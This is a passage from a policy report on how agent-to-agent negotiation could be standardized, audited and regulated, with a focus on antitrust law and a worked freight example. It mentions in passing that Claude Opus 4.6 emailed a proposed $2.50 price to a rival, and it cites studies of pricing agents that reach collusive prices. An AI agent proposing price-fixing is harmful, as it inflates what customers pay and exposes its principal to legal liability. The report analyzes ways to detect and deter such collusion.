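Naveed Ihsanullah asked in Vienna how an audit can identify who was responsible for an agent at the time, once sessions have ended and credentials have expired. An audit that can't do this is of little use for enforcement. The proposed charter left identity to other groups, whose credentials are meant for running systems, not for finding an owner two years later. Kuehlewind (2026) had suggested in May, in *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter*, that the IETF do separate work on audit records. These would cover an agent's identity, who delegated a task to it, what it was authorized to do over time, and where its actions came from. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics*, conclude that A2A needs something similar, because agents that hide their workings from each other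 make it harder to assign liability.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which standardizes web technology, hosts an open community group on agent protocols, but such groups can publish only reports, not W3C standards. Internet Society's *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (catalist)* describes a March meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) that tried to map this work along with efforts at the Linux Foundation and in mobile telephony. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to support industry-led standards. It has also joined the Agentic AI Foundation as a non-voting member. NIST standards are generally voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them.

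Trade bodies may be better than a general committee at writing the terms of a deal. People in each trade already know which terms an advertising deal or a freight contract needs, and a general committee would struggle to decide them. In online advertising, Rijo explains, a publisher's agent could list answering deal proposals as one of its skills. IAB Tech Lab, the industry's standards body, has built reference agents that use MCP first and A2A for conversation.

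### Rules that developers write for their own agents

Developers can change how their agents bargain without waiting for any of these bodies. In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was working on negotiating norms, or rules for how its models should treat agents whose goals conflict with theirs. 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), which summarizes the story, says that Anthropic is considering how often an agent should check with its user during a negotiation and how wary it should be of its counterpart. The company wants agents to be skeptical but not overly suspicious. Anthropic declined to comment to the newspaper.

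Anthropic has also explored having users sign a document that confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Colliander compares this to a power of attorney. The document would be a mandate, as payment protocols use the term, with rules of conduct added. If other developers' agents could read it, a seller could find out, for example, whether a buyer's agent is allowed to bluff. But the buyer would want to hide the part with the price limit.

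Users may not lose much when their agents behave decently. According to Colliander, the hard-nosed agents in Project Swap did only 0.02 better on a scale from 0 to 1, while moving from Haiku to Opus gave an improvement about six times as large. The loss could be greater in a market with real money and strangers, and a developer whose agents were known to be considerate might lose customers to one whose agents weren't.

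Competing developers therefore have reason to want shared norms, and their users have reason to want proof that the norms are followed. A developer's own rules also don't settle who pays when an agent breaks them. Legal IT Insider's *Anthropic’s AI agent-to-agent marketplace experiment* lists three candidates: the organization that deployed the agent, the AI provider and the person who wrote the agent's instructions.

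### Agreements, evidence and prices

Fixing prices is illegal whether people or programs arrange it, but an authority must usually prove that the sellers agreed. The main US cartel statute, section 1 of the Sherman Act, covers contracts, combinations and conspiracies. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that parallel conduct alone is not enough to get a lawsuit past its first stage. Two bicycle shops whose agents gradually reach the same $95 price by watching each other have probably not broken this law, although their customers pay as much as they would to a cartel.

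Messages can supply the missing evidence. In 2016 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) fined Trod, an online poster seller, £163,371 for agreeing with a rival, GB eye, not to undercut each other on Amazon. People made the agreement and used pricing software to carry it out. GB eye escaped a fine by reporting it. In the US, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has long treated invitations to collude as an unfair method of competition, even when the rival ignores them. An email like the one in which Claude Opus 4.6 proposed $2.50 for standard items could therefore get its principal into legal trouble without a reply.

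Sharing a pricing program is a harder case. The Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends apartment rents, over its use of private data from competing landlords. In a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage agreed to stop using such data to set current rents and to train its models only on private data at least 12 months old. In August 2025, a federal appeals court ruled in *Gibson v. Cendyn* that Las Vegas hotels did not restrain trade merely by each licensing the same pricing software. The legal risk therefore depends less on whether rivals use the same agent than on what that agent learns from one and uses for another.

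Some states have gone further. Since January 1, 2026, California has prohibited using or distributing a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. The term covers any method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to influence a price or another commercial term. The law also bans coercing anyone to adopt a recommended price and makes it easier to sue under the state's antitrust act. New York has banned landlords from setting rents with software that coordinates between them, including when they recklessly disregard that it does so. A negotiating agent that learned from several competing sellers' private deals could fall under California's definition, though in most cases a court would still have to find a conspiracy.

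European Union law reaches somewhat beyond agreements. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty also prohibits "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly replace competition with cooperation. *Eturas* (2016), a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, applied this to an online system. The administrator of a Lithuanian travel-booking platform had sent the agencies using it a message saying that the system would cap their discounts at 3%. The court held that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part in a concerted practice. They could rebut the presumption by publicly distancing themselves from the practice, reporting it to the authorities or producing other evidence, such as having systematically given larger discounts. Sending the message did not by itself prove that an agency had read it.

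An agent on a negotiating channel may read a proposal to fix prices without any person knowing. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors state that a firm is responsible for a pricing algorithm under its control, as it is for an employee. A cautious developer would therefore have its agents refuse any such proposal and alert their principals. A channel could make this easier with a standard message that refuses the proposal, files a copy of it and ends the conversation. The refusal would protect the seller that sent it, and the filed copy would show investigators which seller proposed fixing prices.

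The UK's ban on cartels closely resembles Article 101, but the CMA has another power that is better suited to tacit collusion. It can investigate a whole market and order changes without proving that anyone broke the law. Its predecessor used this power in 2014 after finding that the largest cement producers were coordinating. It required one of them to sell a plant, delayed the publication of production and sales data, and banned general letters announcing price increases. An authority with this power could order a channel to stop showing sellers each other's offers, even if no seller had agreed to anything.

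### When competitors write the rules

Companies that write a standard together are subject to competition law. They may agree on how to label a price but not on what the price should be, and the difference can be small in a bargaining protocol. Suppose competing sellers adopt a rule that an agent must explain itself whenever it cuts its price twice in a row, as in Albayaydh and Zhao's rulebook. The rule would help principals catch errors, but it would also discourage price cuts, and a competition authority might ask which effect the sellers intended.

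A developer with a vote on a bargaining standard could write security requirements that only its own agents met. Companies in other industries have used standards against competitors. Makers of steel tubing for electrical wires packed a National Fire Protection Association meeting with new members who voted to keep plastic tubing out of the association's code. In 1988 the US Supreme Court refused to exempt the scheme from antitrust law. In 1982 it had held an engineering society liable because volunteers used the society's name to make a rival's boiler part look unsafe.

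Under the Commission's guidelines, a standard will normally not restrict competition if everyone affected can take part, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to comply, and outsiders can get access on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. A2A does fairly well on these conditions. Its committee meetings are meant to be open to the public, anyone can contribute, and its use is voluntary. A compulsory channel would fail the condition that nobody has to comply, so a legislature should impose it, rather than the companies that wrote the standard.

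### Designed markets, certificates and licenses

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, which also predicts high-frequency negotiation, Tomašev and colleagues classify agent markets by whether people designed them or they emerged on their own, and by how easily money and disruption can pass between them and the human economy (their permeability). They expect a highly permeable market to emerge on its own, but would prefer one that people design and partly close off, so that a crash among agents does not spread to the human economy.

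One of the paper's proposals gives each user's agent the same amount of a virtual currency to bid for scarce resources. Two assistants that wanted the same holiday accommodation would then bid according to how much their users cared about it, regardless of wealth. This suits resources that a public body or an employer hands out, such as appointments or computing time. It suits the bicycle sale less well because the seller wants dollars. Equal budgets also don't make agents equally good at bidding, and Project Deal suggests that users of weaker models would get less for the same money. The paper's plans for oversight are easier to apply to ordinary trade. Agents would carry credentials that others could verify, programs would monitor transactions as they happened, and people would decide the difficult cases.

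Certification would test agents before they trade. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* proposes this for agents that set prices. Colliander reports that Anthropic's researchers had a wider purpose in mind. They point out that American stockbrokers must seek the best available price for their clients, and that brokers and financial advisers must pass licensing exams. Agents might need an equivalent certificate, along with a test of whether they have understood their clients.

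The test of understanding looks practical, since Project Swap measured this with rankings of ten books. Certifying that an agent won't collude is much harder because the result depends on its competitors. Lee found that the same models could reach high or competitive prices depending on which others were in the market. If an authority had certified ten models and wanted to try every possible market of four sellers, it would face

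(10 + 4 − 1)! / (4! × 9!) = 715

combinations, or 14,300 runs at Lee's 20 runs each. That may be affordable for simple simulations, but every new model or substantial change of instructions would call for more. Tran and Yu's agents also changed their behavior when all amounts of money were multiplied by ten. A certificate could screen out agents that propose cartels at the first opportunity, and it should expire when the model changes. It could not replace watching the actual market.

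Licensing the channel's operator would help, and EU rules on financial trading offer a model. Trading venues must be able to halt trading and must require members to test their algorithms. High-frequency traders must keep time-stamped records of every order, including canceled ones. A licensed operator could have similar duties and be banned from trading against its own users. The threat of losing its license for misusing a buyer's limit would be a stronger deterrent than a promise in its terms of service. But licenses are expensive to obtain and tend to protect the firms that already have them.

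Auditors' access is the least developed of these proposals. An independent auditor should be able to check whether the operator's log is complete, which requires neither live access nor buyers' names. A competition authority investigating a particular suspicion needs names and messages. Giving everyone called an "auditor" the same access would expose far more private information than either job requires.

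### Comparing the options

| Option | Lock-in | Deal quality | Collusion | Privacy | Cost to small developers | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No common channel | High | Good in tailored contracts, uneven elsewhere | Tacit collusion remains | Set by each contract or platform | High, one integration per partner | Hard, records are scattered |
| Common format only | Lower | More partners, but ambiguous offers | Easier contact between rivals | Depends on the service | Low | Hard, no neutral record |
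| Recorded and identified | Lower if users can change operators | Clearer offers and fewer disputes | Easier to prove, if rivals cannot read the record | Weaker, even with sealed records | Moderate | Best for talks on the channel |
| Compulsory in some markets | Low between developers, high towards the standard | Consistent, but slow to improve | Hardest to hide on the channel | Weakest | High | Broadest, but agents can still talk elsewhere |
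| Common but closed | Lower | Same as the format allows | Easier contact, hidden from outsiders | Strongest | Low to moderate | Depends on complaints and informers |

One reason to do without a common channel is that nobody yet knows which bargaining rules work best between models from different developers, and separate arrangements let firms find out. Project Deal's agents also managed without a bargaining protocol. But the freedom to choose the rules goes mainly to large firms. The Agentic AI Foundation reports that Huawei has made A2A the standard link between its phone assistant and the apps on its HarmonyOS system, and an app's developer can't realistically propose another. Without a public standard, many small developers will end up following the rules of whichever platform their customers use.

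A common format alone is inexpensive and easy to abandon if something better comes along. Language models can also handle loosely worded offers far better than older software could. But the format makes it easy for any seller's agent to contact a competitor's, and it leaves no neutral record of what they agreed. Dubach's *MCP vs A2A in 2026* cites USB-C, which was adopted everywhere, though cables with the same plug could differ enormously in speed and power until the EU stepped in. Two agents may likewise both "support" a format and still disagree about whether an offer is binding.

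Recording offers and identifying the parties solves that problem for honest users, who can show exactly what they accepted and from whom. It is also the only voluntary option that produces good evidence for a cartel case. But sellers planning a cartel can use another service. They might be careless, as the sellers in many human cartels were, but a standard should not depend on that. A voluntary record is therefore more useful in disputes between buyer and seller than against collusion.

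That gap is the main argument for making the channel compulsory. Once all agents in a market have to bargain there, an authority can compare the record with actual sales, and a delivery with no matching negotiation becomes suspicious. There are two strong objections. First, a compulsory record can be used for surveillance. It could show the lowest salary a job applicant would accept, how urgently someone needed cash, or what they were willing to pay for a treatment. Sealing the record and splitting the keys makes casual snooping difficult, but a later government can change the rules on who gets the keys and so gain access to records that already exist.

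The second objection is that a law would make today's mistakes hard to correct. If regulators had required FIPA's language in 2002, agents would have had to send messages whose official meaning depended on beliefs that nobody could inspect. A2A's committee was able to break compatibility between versions 0.3 and 1.0, although this annoyed developers. If the standard had been compulsory, the change would have needed permission from a legislature or an agency. Both objections are weaker in markets where businesses trade with each other, the sums are large and the law already requires licenses and records. They are strongest for private sales and wages.

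A closed channel lets a small manufacturer ask for a quote without showing the operator what it plans to build, and it leaves no central store of buyers' limits to steal. But it also gives two sellers a convenient, reliable way to plan a cartel in private. Enforcement is still possible because each seller holds a copy of the messages and could hand it over in return for leniency. Signatures would make the messages hard to deny. But leniency only works if the members of the cartel fear being found out some other way, which requires an authority to watch prices.

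### A load from Chicago to Dallas

Freight is a promising market for a channel that records negotiations and identifies the participants, because agents already negotiate rates there and US law requires some records. Suppose a furniture maker needs a truck from Chicago to Dallas on Tuesday and would pay up to $2,200. The trip would cost a carrier $1,800, so the surplus is $400. The furniture maker's agent comes from developer A and the carrier's from developer B.

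Before the agents can bargain, both developers register each version of their agents with the operator, and each principal signs a mandate. The carrier's US Department of Transportation registration number is linked to its agent's signing key, so an investigator can find the responsible company after the session ends. The operator keeps the mandates private.

The furniture maker's agent offers $1,900. The carrier's agent asks for $2,050, plus $60 an hour if loading takes more than two hours. Each offer has fields for the route, pickup time, weight, rate, waiting charges and expiry, along with a plain-language version and room for a short note. The furniture maker's agent accepts, and the deal takes effect when its payment service approves $2,050 and a maximum for waiting charges. If loading takes five hours, the furniture maker owes the carrier another $180, and neither side can claim to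 have understood the terms differently.

Developer B has an extra duty because it may serve dozens of competing carriers. It must not let one carrier's agent use what another carrier's agent has learned about rates, and it shouldn't train a shared model on the carriers' recent private deals. RealPage's settlement is a reasonable guide to what can go wrong. Developer A needs the same separation if it serves competing furniture makers. Both must also keep old versions of their agents so they can be tested after a complaint.

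These duties would burden small developers more than large ones. If certifying a new version cost $300,000, a developer whose agents book a million loads with that version would pay 30 cents per load. A developer whose agents book 10,000 loads would pay $30 per load, or 7.5% of the surplus on this trip. Without cheaper testing for small developers, a rule meant to keep the market competitive could leave only two suppliers of agents.

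The operator has to check identities, keep the sealed record and stop competing carriers from reading each other's bids. It could also publish average rates for each route, but if only two carriers serve a route, each can work out exactly what the other charged from the average. US authorities once treated surveys as generally safe if the data were over three months old and came from at least five firms, with no firm contributing more than 25% of the data. They have withdrawn that guidance, but its thresholds are still a useful minimum for an operator.

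An operator that is paid to arrange trucking may legally be a freight broker, which would require it to register and post a $75,000 bond or trust fund. Federal rules already require brokers to keep a record of each transaction for three years and let the parties review it, but many brokers' contracts have carriers waive that right. A channel's terms should prohibit such waivers, or the record will mostly benefit the company that holds it.

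Suppose the same three carriers win most loads on this route. They seem to take turns, and rates fall by $150 whenever a fourth carrier bids. The operator preserves the messages and reports the pattern to a competition authority, which in the US would be the FTC or the Justice Department. With a court order, the authority gets the second key from the independent custodian and opens the three carriers' records for that route, but not the records of the furniture maker's other purchases.

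If the operator finds a message such as "you take Tuesdays and we'll take Thursdays", it has evidence of an agreement and knows which companies' agents made it. It would also check for a harmless explanation, such as one carrier subcontracting loads to another. If it finds only bids that react to other bids, a US cartel case would probably fail, but the operator's own rules can go further than the law. It could switch the route to sealed bids and hide the carriers' names until a deal is done, without accusing anyone. Suspending a carrier would need stronger evidence and a hearing before someone who doesn't work for the operator.

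The carriers' agents could still have arranged everything by email. The authority would then find only a suspicious pattern of prices in the record, but it would have complete, comparable bids from which to calculate how much customers overpaid.
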